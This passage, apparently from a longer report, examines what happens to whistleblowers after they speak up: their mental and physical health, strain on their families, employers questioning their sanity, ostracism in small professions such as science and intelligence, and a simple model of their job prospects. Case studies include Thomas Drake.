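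Whistleblowers without access to a reward have to rely on a settlement or a retaliation claim. A nurse who reports unsafe staffing and then loses her job could win compensation if she can show that the hospital dismissed her for reporting. If she leaves because of the strain and cannot prove retaliation, she may have to bear the whole loss and any legal bills herself.

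## Mental health, physical health and family life

Whistleblowers who answer health surveys report far more anxiety, depression and poor sleep than other people, often years after they spoke up. It is less clear how much of this illness their whistleblowing caused, because researchers have usually measured whistleblowers' health only afterwards, and mostly among people in touch with a support group.

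The research is also sparse. *The hidden mental health burden of corruption in healthcare* (Nanthakumaran, Orjiakor and Balabanova, 2026) reviewed 25 sources on corruption and mental health, only one of which examined retaliation against whistleblowers.

### Twenty-seven Dutch whistleblowers

*Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues, 2018) provides the most useful comparison between whistleblowers and other people. The researchers studied 27 people in the Netherlands who had reported misconduct outside their organisation, for example to an inspectorate or the media. A Dutch expert group on whistleblowing posted questionnaires to 31 people it was in contact with, and 16 replied. A government advice office then invited others by email, and 11 replied, but the researchers don't know how many people received the invitation.

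The researchers matched each whistleblower with five people from a national survey panel by sex, age group, level of education and whether they lived with a partner or children. They did not match on employment, because losing a job may be part of the harm. They also drew groups of cancer patients and people with work disabilities from the panel.

Participants answered five questions about their mood over the past month. The researchers classed a person's mental health as poor if their score was in the worst fifth of everyone in the comparison. The researchers also asked about general health.

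| Group | People | Poor mental health | Poor general health | Worse health than a year ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | 27 | 44% | 35% | 33% |
| Matched controls | 135 | 7% | 14% | 13% |
| Cancer patients | 130 | 24% | 65% | 57% |
| People with work disabilities | 194 | 34% | 67% | 39% |

(The published table gives a count of 19 for the matched controls with poor mental health, but only a count of 10 fits the percentage and the odds ratio printed beside it.)

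Whistleblowers were about six times as likely as their matched controls to have poor mental health and more than twice as likely to rate their general health as poor. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain either difference.

The comparison with cancer patients is much less certain. Van der Velden and colleagues describe the two groups' mental health as similar after adjusting for age, employment and other differences, but their margin of error runs from whistleblowers having somewhat lower odds of poor mental health than cancer patients to having about five times the odds. With only 27 whistleblowers, the study is too small to narrow that range.

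The whistleblowers also filled in parts of the Symptom Checklist-90-Revised about the past seven days. These parts covered anxiety, depression, agoraphobia (fear of public places), sleeping problems, and distrust and sensitivity towards other people. The researchers called symptoms severe if a score fell in the top fifth of a Dutch norm sample. They treated a score in the top twentieth as a sign of a mental disorder, but nobody interviewed the whistleblowers to make a diagnosis. Of the 27 whistleblowers, 23 (85 per cent) had severe symptoms of at least one kind, and 13 (48 per cent) scored in the top twentieth on at least one scale.

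The 85 per cent figure is less remarkable than it looks. By definition, about 20 per cent of the norm sample score in the top fifth on any one scale, but people had five chances to do so. If the five kinds of symptom were unrelated, the share of ordinary people with at least one severe score would be:

*1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent*

The symptoms tend to occur together, since depressed people often sleep badly, so the real share must be between 20 and 67 per cent. By the same reasoning, between 5 and 23 per cent of the general population would reach the clinical level. The whistleblowers' 48 per cent is at least double that, so it is better evidence that they were unusually ill. However, the norms come from a manual published in 1986, and Dutch people may have answered such questions differently by 2016.

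The sample is also small. Even if the 27 were a random sample of Dutch whistleblowers who go outside their organisation, 13 out of 27 would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 31 to 66 per cent.

The respondents were not a random sample, so that margin doesn't cover the error from recruitment. Suppose that 20 per cent of all such whistleblowers have poor mental health, and that they are three times as likely as the others to be in touch with a support body and answer its letter. About 43 per cent of respondents would then have poor mental health, almost exactly what the researchers found. Even a true rate of 20 per cent would be nearly three times the rate among the matched controls.

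About half the participants had reported before 2012, at least four years before the survey. Their health did not differ significantly from that of people who had reported later, and van der Velden and colleagues suggest that the problems are rather persistent. But each group had only 13 or 14 people, so even a difference between 36 and 62 per cent reaching the clinical level would not have been statistically significant. The study shows that some people are still ill after four years, but not whether whistleblowers usually recover.

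Rothschild and Miethe found similar rates in the United States in the 1990s. Of the whistleblowers they studied, 84 per cent described severe depression or anxiety and 69 per cent described declining physical health, according to van der Velden and colleagues. Both teams found their participants through organisations that help whistleblowers, so the agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it seems.

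### Whistleblowers named in the South Korean press

A larger study, *The Negative Health Effects of External Whistleblowing*, avoided part of this problem by using news reports to find participants. The study is a manuscript held by Middlesex University in London. Its researchers searched a South Korean news database for everyone the press had identified as an external whistleblower since 1990. They found 157 people, obtained contact details for 143 and received answers from 127, or 81 per cent of the full list, so the study was less likely to miss people who had recovered and moved on. The researchers offered each participant about $150.

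The 127 whistleblowers had reported wrongdoing six years earlier on average, and 81 had been dismissed. In the questionnaire, they rated how far they had experienced each of 36 symptoms in the past six months, from 1 ("do not agree at all") to 5 ("completely agree"). Emotional symptoms such as anger and anxiety averaged 3.1. Physical symptoms such as headaches and insomnia averaged 2.8, problems with memory and concentration 2.7, and behaviour such as heavier drinking or avoiding people 2.6.

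These averages are hard to interpret because the study had no comparison group and many of the symptoms are common. In *Prevalence and nature of workplace bullying and harassment*, a survey of workers in England, about a third of those who had not been bullied reported fatigue or trouble sleeping in the past month. The Korean results are more useful for comparing whistleblowers with each other.

Dismissed whistleblowers had higher average scores on all 36 symptoms, though the difference was statistically significant for only seven. Once the researchers allowed for household income, dismissal no longer made a significant difference to any of the four groups of symptoms. Lower income went with worse symptoms of every kind. The researchers suggest that protecting whistleblowers from a rapid loss of income could matter more than a right to claim unfair dismissal.

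The data do not fully support that conclusion. Dismissal is a main cause of low income, so adjusting for income removes much of the harm done by dismissal from the estimate. Poor health could also cause low income, since people who are too ill to work earn less.

Emotional symptoms seemed to ease with time. Each extra year since the disclosure was associated with a score about 0.04 points lower on a five-point scale, or about 0.4 points for ten years. An extra two million won a month in household income, roughly $1,700, was associated with a difference of about the same size. Physical and behavioural symptoms were also milder among people who had reported longer ago, but the difference in memory and concentration was too small to be significant. The researchers compared people who had reported in different years rather than following the same people over time, and those cases may have differed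 in other ways.

Reporting with colleagues gave no clear protection. People who had reported in larger groups had slightly more physical symptoms, and the researchers wonder whether disagreement or betrayal within the group caused this. Only 22 of the 127 participants had reported with anyone else, so a few difficult cases could have produced the result.

### Does reporting cause the illness?

If a whistleblower is depressed three years after reporting, the cause may be the employer's retaliation, the loss of income or the lawsuit. It may also be the wrongdoing itself, since a nurse who watches colleagues mistreat patients may lose sleep whether or not she reports it. The depression may also have begun before the whistleblower saw any wrongdoing.

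Van der Velden and colleagues argue that more than 80 per cent of their participants are very unlikely to have been ill before they reported wrongdoing. That is probably true, but a large minority of ordinary people would have a severe score on at least one of the five scales, so some of the 85 per cent would have had one even if they had never reported anything.

To isolate the effect of reporting, researchers need people who faced the same kind of wrongdoing and kept quiet. *What determines the 'culture of silence'?* allows such a comparison for sexual harassment at a large Swedish university. Among harassed staff and doctoral students who answered a standard mental health questionnaire, 37 per cent of those who had reported the harassment had poor mental health, compared with 38 per cent of those who had not.

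With only 81 reporters, the study could have missed a difference of about ten percentage points in either direction. It also left out anyone who had already quit the university, and reporting a colleague's harassment differs from exposing fraud by an organisation's leaders. Still, the researchers did not recruit through a support group, and they did not find the large gap seen among the Dutch whistleblowers. Workforce surveys found milder treatment than studies of known whistleblowers did, and they may also find smaller health differences.

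### What studies of bullying add

No prospective study has followed whistleblowers from before their report, but several have followed employees who were bullied, and bullying is a common form of retaliation. In a national survey for New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman, four in ten people who said they had made a protected disclosure also said they had been bullied or harassed. Bjørkelo (2013), in *Workplace bullying after whistleblowing*, argued that researchers should connect the study of whistleblowing with that of bullying, and described depression and symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress among people bullied after reporting.

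The largest of these studies, *Self-reported workplace bullying and subsequent risk of diagnosed mental disorders* (Conway, Erlangsen and colleagues, 2025), combined 14 surveys of 75,252 people in Denmark between 2004 and 2014. Each survey asked about bullying, and the researchers used national registers to see who later received a hospital diagnosis of a mental disorder or collected a prescription for a psychiatric drug. They analysed only people with no record of either since 1995. Earlier illness is therefore much less likely to explain the results, although the registers would miss symptoms that had never led to treatment.

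Bullied employees later received a diagnosis at a rate 37 per cent higher than other employees (margin of error 17 to 59 per cent) and collected prescriptions at a rate 43 per cent higher. If 20 in every 1,000 employees who were not bullied received a diagnosis over some period, about 27 in every 1,000 bullied employees would.

In Norway, Einarsen and Nielsen (2014) surveyed 1,613 employees twice, five years apart. Men who had been bullied at the start had more anxiety and depression five years later, even after the researchers allowed for their initial mental health and any change of job. They found no such effect in women. In the Danish study, however, the increase in hospital diagnoses was significant only among women, so neither result is a sound basis for saying that one sex suffers more.

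Illness can also come before bullying. *Workplace bullying and mental distress* (2011) followed 1,971 Norwegian employees for about two years. Bullying predicted later distress, but employees who were distressed at the start also had 2.3 times the odds of being bullied two years later. *Mental Health Problems as a Risk Factor for Workplace Bullying* cites a pooled analysis of seven studies, with more than 18,000 participants, that estimated the odds at 1.74 times. Colleagues may pick on someone who seems vulnerable, or a depressed person may be quicker to see hostility in ordinary behaviour. A badly run workplace could also make people ill first and expose them to bullying later.

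In *Killing two birds with one stone*, employees who initially had more mental health problems were more likely to say at follow-up that they had witnessed bullying. If the same is true of other kinds of wrongdoing, some whistleblowers will have been in worse mental health than their colleagues before they reported anything. This would not show whether their reports were accurate.

The bullying studies make it likely that sustained mistreatment after a report damages mental health, even in people who were well when it began. They also show that the harm can last for years. However, their estimates of the size of the effect cannot be applied directly to whistleblowers. A whistleblower may lose both job and savings during a long dispute, which could do more damage than bullying does to an employee who keeps the same salary and has no court case. A whistleblower whose manager thanks them and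 fixes the problem may suffer none of this harm.

The cohort studies also give reason to doubt that retaliation explains the whole sixfold gap between the Dutch whistleblowers and their controls. The 37 per cent increase in first hospital diagnoses is far smaller, though a hospital diagnosis is a stricter measure than a poor score on five questions about mood. The gap most likely reflects harm from retaliation and lost income, the way the participants were found, and perhaps some earlier illness.

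Researchers could settle much of this with Denmark's registers. They would need to add a question to a large workforce survey about whether people had seen wrongdoing and reported it, and then compare later prescriptions between witnesses who reported it and witnesses who did not.

### Partners and children

Forty-six per cent of the Dutch whistleblowers said that reporting had affected their family life very negatively. Among those to whom the questions applied, 43 per cent said the same of their relationship with their partner and 26 per cent of their relationship with their children. In Rothschild and Miethe's American study, 53 per cent reported problems with family relations.

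These answers all come from the whistleblowers themselves. Van der Velden and colleagues point out that researchers have concentrated on whistleblowers rather than on their partners, children and friends. A depressed father may think he has damaged his relationship with his children when they don't think so, or he may not notice how worried they are. Strained relationships also don't necessarily end. Dey and colleagues found no increase in divorces, though their records missed most divorces.

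Interviews show some of the ways harm reaches a whistleblower's family. For *Mental Heath as a Weapon*, Kenny, Fotaki and Scriver (2018) interviewed 22 whistleblowers in the United States and Europe. One of them, Georgia, had given evidence about malpractice at an Irish financial institution where her partner also worked. She said the institution refused him finance to complete houses he was building, dismissed him and pursued him over mortgage arrears. He stopped eating, sat up all night and stayed in bed all day.

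Ernst, a Swiss banker who had disclosed that his bank was helping clients evade tax, said that private detectives had kept his family under surveillance. Both he and his daughter needed mental health care. A court later reprimanded the bank for intimidating the family.

In both cases the employer's actions directly affected the family. Perhaps more often, families suffer because money is short and one parent thinks about little except the case. Michael, who had reported money laundering at an American firm, said he spent all day at home on leave "churning" over the dispute, while his opponents had jobs to do.

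### Suicidal feelings

Some whistleblowers have suicidal thoughts. In the South Korean questionnaire, the average score for suicidal thoughts was 2.4 out of 5 among dismissed whistleblowers and 1.9 among the others. Both averages are below the middle of the scale, but a few people could still have been in great distress. In the Horuragi Foundation's earlier interviews with 42 South Korean whistleblowers, six had received psychiatric help for severe depression and suicidal thoughts.

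None of these studies counted deaths, so they can't show whether whistleblowers are more likely than other people to die by suicide. They also can't establish what causes suicidal feelings among whistleblowers. *Whistleblowers' mental health attacked by firms* (2016), a University of Warwick press release, states that organisations' treatment of whistleblowers left some of them suicidal, but interviews can't separate the effects of that treatment from other influences. Suicidal feelings usually have several causes, which may include earlier illness, debt, isolation and loss of sleep as well as retaliation. Anyone who has them needs help straight away from a doctor or a crisis service, whatever stage their case has reached.

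### When employers use illness against the report

Some employers respond to a report by questioning the mental health of the person who made it. According to van der Velden and colleagues, an earlier review found that 10 to 42 per cent of whistleblowers in various studies had been sent to a psychiatrist as a reprisal. Kenny, Fotaki and Scriver interviewed people who described how this can happen.

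Peter, a senior risk executive at a large British bank, repeatedly warned about dangerous lending before the bank made him redundant in 2005. After he brought a legal claim, the bank had its own audit firm write a supposedly independent report on his allegations, but much of the report was about him. It described him as "emotional and not reasoned, measured or coherent", and someone leaked it to the press. By then Peter was sleeping badly and drinking heavily.

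Tudor had become depressed after reporting wrongdoing at his bank and was claiming unfair dismissal. He said the bank sent him to experts who specialised in court evidence rather than to doctors who treated patients. He looked up the first one online and concluded that the man had spent his career denying that post-traumatic stress disorder existed.

These tactics can work because they turn a consequence of retaliation into a reason to doubt the report. For example, an employee files a report, colleagues and managers treat her badly, and she becomes anxious and starts to lose her temper. Her employer then points to her behaviour as evidence that she was unreliable all along. But a depressed engineer can still have proof that test results were falsified, and an investigator can check the results without knowing anything about her health.

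The law can make the problem worse. A whistleblower who wants compensation for psychological harm has to show that she is ill, and the employer can use the same medical evidence to attack her credibility. Many of the people Kenny, Fotaki and Scriver interviewed therefore hid their symptoms. Peter learned not to show anger. Tudor was off sick with depression for three years, but told friends only that he had accepted a redundancy package. Several people would discuss their mental health only off the record, even though the researchers promised them anonymity. Tudor, Peter and Michael eventually settled their cases under the strain.

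Because of this secrecy, surveys may miss some illness, especially if people fear that an employer could obtain their answers. Any undercounting would counteract the recruitment bias that inflates the rates, though nobody knows by how much.

Like other interview studies, this one can't show how often employers behave this way, and it gives only the whistleblowers' side. The researchers acknowledge that their own emphasis on mental health may have encouraged participants to describe painful experiences as mental health problems.

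An employer may also have a genuine reason to ask for a medical assessment, such as concern that a pilot is too ill to fly. In 2008 Victor van Wulfen, a Dutch air force pilot, noticed that colleagues at Eindhoven Air Base were untrained and did not always follow safety procedures. Transparency International's *Meet Victor van Wulfen, Dutch air force pilot and whistleblower* recounts that he was sent home because of so-called psychological problems and was vindicated almost five years later. Concern for safety could have justified checking his fitness to fly, but it would also have been a reason to check the procedures at once. Useful signs of an employer's motive are whether anyone is still investigating the report and whether the employee can choose or challenge the doctor. Prosecutors demanded that Ernst undergo three evaluations by court-appointed psychiatrists. He refused because he felt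 healthy and was not allowed to bring his lawyer or an independent psychologist.

### Recovery and support

Many whistleblowers with serious symptoms get medical help. Of the 13 Dutch participants with clinical-level symptoms, eight had been in contact with mental health services in the past year and five had not. Twenty-two of all 27 participants had seen their family doctor, and 15 of them said their visits were related to whistleblowing. Van der Velden and colleagues recommend that doctors check for mental health problems when they learn that a patient is a whistleblower.

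There is little evidence about which treatment works best for whistleblowers. Van der Velden and colleagues knew of no randomised trial of any programme to protect them or help them recover. Bjørkelo advises clinicians to balance a client's need to retell the story against the need to treat depression or trauma. This may be especially hard for whistleblowers involved in a lawsuit, because lawyers keep asking them to retell it.

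Practical help could relieve some of the strain. Protect, which offers free legal advice in Britain, says in its *Impact Report 2025* (2026) that many of its callers have mental ill-health as a result of whistleblowing. Of the small number who gave feedback, 89 per cent said they understood their rights and options better after speaking to an adviser. Knowing the deadline for a claim may well help someone sleep better, but Protect did not measure callers' health before and after the advice.

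Kenny and colleagues concluded from their survey and interviews that meaningful work after a disclosure can ease its effects on physical and mental health. The link probably runs in both directions, because people who are recovering are better able to find and keep a job. If work does help, blacklisting harms whistleblowers' health as well as their income.

Recovery can take a long time even for a whistleblower who stays employed. Annie Norman, the Scottish nurse whose employer moved her nine times, needed medical support during the dispute. According to the University of Galway, a permanent post in infection control eventually gave her the stability she had lacked. In 2021, eleven years after she first raised her concerns, she received compensation for the damage to her mental health. She now advises other whistleblowers.

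## Ostracism and retaliation in small professions

Whistleblowers who keep their jobs or find new ones may still face ostracism. Colleagues may stop sharing news with a whistleblower, go to lunch without her and ask someone else to join the next project. An accountant can often move to a firm where nobody has heard of the report, but a specialist in a field of a few hundred people may have nowhere to go, because the people who avoid her also decide whom to hire, publish and fund.

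### Punishment and caution

Some colleagues exclude a whistleblower to punish them. They may see the report as a betrayal, or blame it for a lost contract. Others bear no grudge and only want to stay out of trouble. They may worry that managers are watching whom they talk to, or that the whistleblower will report them next.

Colleagues may shun a whistleblower as punishment or out of caution, and the motive affects what an employer can do about it. A company can discipline a manager who organises a boycott, but it can't make people want to work with someone. Punishment also tends to come from people the report hurt, while colleagues at a new workplace that had nothing to do with the report may still be cautious.

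Whistleblowers usually have to guess their colleagues' motives, and researchers have seldom asked the colleagues. Of the 34 studies that Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed, 31 covered only the whistleblower's side, and one examined other groups such as peers. Experiments fill part of this gap because researchers can control what people know about a whistleblower and see whether they choose to work with that person.

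### Experiments on working with a whistleblower

In *Who Gets Stitches?*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, Sommerfeldt (2021) asked 227 business students to imagine installing lawn sprinklers in a team of four. One teammate committed misconduct, another reported him, and the company removed the offender from the team. The student and the fourth member had not seen the misconduct. Each student then divided the last 30 hours of the job between working with the whistleblower, with the fourth member and alone.

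Students who knew that Kevin had made the report gave him an average of 9.3 hours and John 12.3. With the usual margin of error, the gap is between about one and five hours. When the company had paid Kevin a $300 reward, students gave him 7.8 hours and John 12.6, and they rated Kevin as more selfish.

These students had no misconduct of their own to hide, and David's removal had not harmed them, so guilt and revenge don't explain their behavior well. Sommerfeldt argues that people expect someone who has reported once to do it again, perhaps over an innocent mistake. The dissertation quotes a whistleblower from an earlier interview study who felt that colleagues treated him "as if I was contagious or radioactive". He guessed that someone had warned them that he would report them too.

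The avoidance was mild. Students still gave Kevin slightly more time than the roughly 8.4 hours they kept for working alone. Real colleagues might be kinder to someone they have known for years, or much harsher if their bonuses or promotions were at stake.

Keeping Kevin's name secret removed the effect of the reward, but it may also have spread suspicion across the team. Students who didn't know who had made the report gave Kevin and John about 10.3 hours each, less than John received when students knew he was not the whistleblower. But more than half of these students split the time into three equal parts, which could explain the result by itself.

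Sommerfeldt therefore ran a second experiment with 156 accounting students, who imagined being on a team of seven. They chose three partners for the next job from among their five remaining teammates and people outside the team. Students who knew the whistleblower's identity picked 2.4 teammates on average, and those who didn't picked 1.7.

In one version of the first experiment, the company kept Kevin's name secret, but students could work out that he had made the report because he had been working with David at the time. Sommerfeldt found no detectable difference between this version and the one in which management named Kevin. In a small profession, perhaps only two or three people on a specialist team could have seen a particular piece of wrongdoing, so colleagues may identify the whistleblower even if the employer keeps the name confidential.

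*Nobody likes a rat* (Reuben and Stephenson, 2013) used a laboratory game in which people could lie for personal gain and other members of their group could report the lie. In groups with fixed membership, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable. When groups could choose their members, they generally shunned people who had reported lies, even when the group had no liars. As a result, groups could form in which lying was common.

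Whistleblowers are easier to exclude in professions where people choose whom they work with. Scientists choose their co-authors, and partners in a small consultancy choose whom to bring in, so they can shut out a whistleblower without doing anything that looks like retaliation. A whistleblower on a factory line still has people to work with, because the shift schedule determines who works together.

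A supportive employer can reduce ostracism but probably can't end it. In a 2020 study by Curtis and colleagues, which Sommerfeldt cites, people ostracised a whistleblower less when company policy encouraged reporting, but some still did.

### Losing a professional identity

C. Fred Alford, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, studied how whistleblowers understood what had happened to them. His book *Whistleblowers* (2016, first published in 2001) draws on interviews and on time he spent with whistleblowers, including at a retreat.

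One man in the book worked for a state agency that had failed to test well water near sites where hazardous materials had been dumped. After his boss repeatedly refused to let him testify about it, he told a state senator. The agency fired him shortly afterwards. A civil service commission forced it to take him back, but it gave him no work and put him in a former janitor's closet.

An employment survey would count this man as a success because he had his job back. But he no longer did the work that had made him a professional, and his employer had made it plain to everyone that he didn't belong. In 2007 Alford described another whistleblower who came to believe that others wished she had never existed.

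This kind of loss is probably worse in a small profession. Someone who has spent 20 years in a narrow specialty may have met most of her friends through it, and her reputation may mean little to anyone outside it. A well-paid job in another field would restore her income but not her reputation.

Alford's interviews show why whistleblowers can feel ruined after a result that looks fair on paper, but not how common such losses are.

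Alford also told Maryland Today, his university's news site, that most whistleblowers want publicity because it protects them. Everyone at the retreat talked about a news crew that was due to visit, and they were very disappointed when it didn't come. An employer may well hesitate to fire someone journalists are following. In a small field, though, potential employers and collaborators learn about the report from the same coverage.

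### How a small field works

In a hypothetical case, a young biologist reports that the head of her laboratory faked images in a paper. Only six other laboratories do the same kind of work. Former students of the man she accused run two of them, and he has written papers with the heads of two more. When she applies for a job, somebody on the hiring committee has already heard the story. That person may ring an old friend for an opinion, and the conversation leaves no record.

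In a small profession, the same few people judge much of a whistleblower's other work. One may edit the main journal, another may review her grant application, and a third may help choose speakers for the annual conference. If each marks her down slightly because she seems difficult, she may lose out whenever the competition is close, even if they never coordinate. Most applications for competitive grants fail anyway, so it is hard to tell whether her report of wrongdoing made the difference.

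Junior people are the most exposed because they depend on references from the people they might report. Horbach, Breit and colleagues (2020) surveyed eight European universities for *On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct*, which analyses reporting in terms of these power relations.

American data suggest that junior researchers may be more reluctant to report misconduct. For *Whistleblowers in Research Misconduct Cases*, Greene, Bonito and colleagues (2011) interviewed 102 research integrity officers, who handle misconduct allegations at universities. Among the latest people to make a formal allegation, 71 per cent held higher-status posts such as professor or scientist, and 23 per cent were students, technicians or other junior staff. Some officers had only ever met people who decided against making a formal allegation, and six of the 11 people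 they described were junior. Eleven cases are too few to establish a difference, but the pattern would fit with junior researchers fearing the consequences more.

A small field can also help a whistleblower. Its members may know her work well enough to dismiss a rumour that she is incompetent, and they may be able to check her evidence. If they conclude that she was right, the person she accused may lose influence over hiring and grants. Members' shared opinion matters more in a small field, whether or not it is fair.

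### Scientists who reported misconduct

The best figures for a small profession come from American biomedical research. In 1993 the Office of Research Integrity, the federal agency that oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the Public Health Service, commissioned the Research Triangle Institute to survey whistleblowers. The office's *Annual Report 1995* (1996) summarised the results for 68 people whose cases had closed.

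The institute then sent a similar questionnaire to scientists whom investigators had cleared of misconduct, and 54 completed it. The Los Angeles Times article *A Question of Integrity* covers both surveys and gives further figures for the whistleblowers.

| | Whistleblowers | Cleared scientists |
|---|---|---|
| At least one negative consequence | 69% | 60% |
| Serious consequence, such as losing a job or promotion | 25% | 17% |
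| Ostracism | About 25% | 21% |
| Loss of research support | About 20% | 17% |
| Overall effect neutral | 62% | 57% |
| Overall effect negative | 28% | 39% |

(The overall effect covers careers, professional activities and personal lives for the whistleblowers, but only careers for the cleared scientists.)

Almost a third of the whistleblowers reported no harm, and most thought the overall effect had been neutral. Sixty-eight per cent said they would make another allegation, and 12 per cent said they probably would. More than half of those who had suffered severe consequences would report again.

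Whistleblowers in science reported delays in the review of their papers and the processing of their grant applications, and some said they had lost travel money. They blamed their institutions, colleagues, professional societies and the people they had accused. They most often held institutional officials responsible for the most serious consequences, probably because officials control jobs and tenure.

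The Office of Research Integrity found that whistleblowers suffered negative consequences whether or not investigators had confirmed their allegations. The group must therefore have included some whose allegations were not confirmed, although the Los Angeles Times wrote that investigators had upheld the allegations of all 68 whistleblowers.

*The fallout* (Lubalin and Matheson, 1999) compared whistleblowers with scientists who had been accused of misconduct and cleared. While cases were under way, the whistleblowers had more negative experiences, and more severe ones. In the longer run, most people in both groups saw little effect on their careers, though those who did see an effect usually thought it was bad. The cleared scientists did worse than the whistleblowers on mental health, physical health and self-esteem. According to the Office of Research Integrity, 78 per cent of the cleared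 scientists said the accusation had harmed their mental health.

The similar rates of ostracism suggest that colleagues often avoid anyone involved in a scandal, whether accuser or accused. If they had shunned whistleblowers mainly to punish them for reporting, the gap between whistleblowers and cleared scientists would probably be larger. But some colleagues may have avoided cleared scientists because they still thought them guilty. The groups are also too small to rule out a moderate difference.

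The surveys probably missed some of the people who did worst. Of the cleared scientists who replied, 94 per cent were still doing research, but someone who had left science would have been harder to find. In the Office of Research Integrity data, the researchers traced 89 per cent of those whose cases ended after a preliminary inquiry but only 70 per cent of those who faced a full investigation. Neither survey included scientists who had no part in any case, so the results can't show how many careers would have stalled anyway.

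Even so, the results count against the idea that reporting misconduct usually ends a scientific career. They also show that some whistleblowers can fare terribly even when the average outcome is good. In the mid-1990s The Scientist, a magazine for researchers, reported that Carolyn Phinney, who had won $1.246 million in court after blowing the whistle, had suffered post-traumatic stress disorder and was unemployed.

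Lubalin and Matheson advised institutions to act quickly and limit who can see information about a case. They also wanted both sides to know that they were likely to suffer if the case became notorious or they hired a lawyer. Publicity may do harm by spreading the story through the field. But bitter cases also attract more reporters and lawyers, so some of the people in them would probably have suffered anyway.

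The government later tried to repeat the survey of whistleblowers, but by then officials were interpreting the confidentiality rules so strictly that the Office of Research Integrity couldn't give researchers a list of names. Greene and colleagues therefore interviewed integrity officers instead. Of the 70 who answered questions about difficult cases, 15 (21 per cent) had dealt with a whistleblower whom peers had ostracised.

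That percentage is a share of officers, not of whistleblowers. Officers who had handled formal allegations had met 8.5 whistleblowers each on average, so the 70 had probably met about 600. If each of the 15 had seen only one case of ostracism, the rate among whistleblowers would be about 2.5 per cent, a tenth of the rate whistleblowers themselves had reported in 1995. Some officers may have seen several cases, but much of the gap probably exists because few people tell a university official that their colleagues are shunning them, so officers don't hear about most ostracism.

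Thirteen of the 15 officers had responded by moving the whistleblower to another job. A move may bring relief at a university with many laboratories. But it can take a researcher away from her own project, and it won't help if the people who avoid her are at other universities. Only 19 per cent of the officers said they discuss possible damage to reputation or career when they first speak to someone who is thinking of reporting.

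### A simple model of the job search

A hypothetical example can show how much the size of a field might matter. Suppose a whistleblower applies to *n* employers, each of which would have had a chance *q* of offering her a job if she had not made the report. A share *s* of these employers refuse to hire her because of the report, and the rest treat her like any other applicant.

An employer makes an offer only if it is willing to consider her and then chooses her, so the chance of an offer from any one employer is *q*(1 − *s*). The chance that this employer makes no offer is 1 − *q*(1 − *s*). If employers decide independently, multiplying this figure by itself *n* times gives the chance that she gets no offers at all. Subtracting the result from 1 gives:

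*chance of at least one offer = 1 − (1 − q(1 − s))ⁿ*

If *q* is 0.3, each employer would normally have a 30 per cent chance of making the whistleblower an offer. With five employers, she would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one offer if she had never reported anything. That chance falls to 56 per cent if half of employers refuse her because of the report, and to 27 per cent if 80 per cent refuse. With 50 employers, she would be almost certain to get an offer even if half refused.

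A level of hostility that would be a nuisance in a large field can therefore end a career in a small one. This may partly explain why accounts of whistleblowers' later work differ so much. But nobody has measured *s* in any profession, and the hiring experiments show only that some evaluators become more reluctant, so the model can't predict anyone's real chances.

Reapplying the next year helps less than one might expect, because employers who object to the report may keep objecting. Suppose each of the five employers has a 50 per cent chance of rejecting her permanently, and otherwise considers her afresh each year. After two years she would have a 77 per cent chance of at least one offer, compared with 97 per cent if she had not made the report. If the chance of permanent rejection is 80 per cent, there is a 33 per cent chance that all five reject her permanently, in which case she will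 get no offer however long she waits.

The assumption that employers decide independently is the least realistic one, because employers in a small field talk to each other and several may rely on the same former supervisor's opinion. If that supervisor calls the whistleblower a troublemaker, five employers may turn her down because of that one opinion.

At the opposite extreme, all employers share the same opinion of her. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that they all refuse to hire her and a 50 per cent chance that they all ignore the report. On average, half of employers still refuse, but she now has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to find work with any of them.

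| Number of employers | No report | Half refuse, each deciding independently | 50% chance that all refuse together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 83% | 56% | 42% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 50% |

If employers share one opinion of a whistleblower, having more of them hardly improves her chances. She would have a slightly better chance with five employers who judge her independently than with 50 who all share the same opinion. Real fields probably fall somewhere between these extremes. A shared opinion can also help a whistleblower, since one respected person who vouches for her may persuade several employers at once.

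Counting employers can also understate the number of separate hiring decisions. A health service may employ most of the nurses in a region, but many different managers do the hiring. Annie Norman, the Scottish nurse whose employer kept moving her between posts, found a new role in 2018. According to the University of Galway, the details of her past as a whistleblower did not come up in her interviews, and her new managers were compassionate and supportive. Other whistleblowers she met through the Patients First campaign had also given her emotional support and taught her how to raise her concerns with her member of the Scottish Parliament.

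Norman's is a single case, but it suggests that a nurse can make a fresh start in her profession if her next manager doesn't know about the report or doesn't mind it.

### When one authority controls access to the work

Some occupations come close to the extreme version of the model. Most jobs in American intelligence require a security clearance, the government's permission to see secret information. Many agencies and contractors hire for this work, but none can give a cleared job to someone who has lost the clearance. A single decision to revoke a clearance can therefore shut a whistleblower out of all these jobs, even if some employers admire what the person did.

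Thomas Drake had spent his whole career in intelligence. He served for ten years in the Air Force, then worked for 12 years as a CIA analyst and a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He joined the NSA's staff in 2001. He reported what he believed was billions of dollars in waste and abuse to his superiors, Congress and the inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department.

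Drake's isolation began while he was still employed. According to the Government Accountability Project (2018), whose lawyers represented him, managers removed his responsibilities, moved him off projects and put him in a meaningless position. He later spoke to a reporter for the *Baltimore Sun*, though he says he revealed nothing classified. He resigned under pressure in 2008.

In 2010 the government charged Drake with ten offences, five of them under the Espionage Act, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. Smithsonian Magazine reported that prosecutors made a deal four days before the trial in June 2011, after losing key rulings on classified evidence. Drake pleaded guilty to improper use of a government computer and was sentenced to community service. A former Justice Department spokesman later said the case may have been an "ill-considered choice for prosecution", according to the Portland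 Press Herald.

By then Drake had lost his pension and a job that paid $155,000 a year, and had spent much of his savings on his defence. He was working in an Apple store near Washington. In *Former high-ranking NSA official reflects on life after whistleblowing*, an interview with the student newspaper The Black & White, he said that the loss of his clearance, the indictment and the continuing investigations had made it hard to find other work. Apple had told him he could stay unless a court convicted him of a felony.

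His friends had mostly been other national security experts, and those friendships fell apart during the case. Some of them may have thought he had betrayed the agency. Others probably had a practical reason to keep away, since people with clearances may fear that contact with a man under investigation for leaking secrets will endanger their own jobs. In a field that depends on clearances, this caution alone could isolate someone almost completely.

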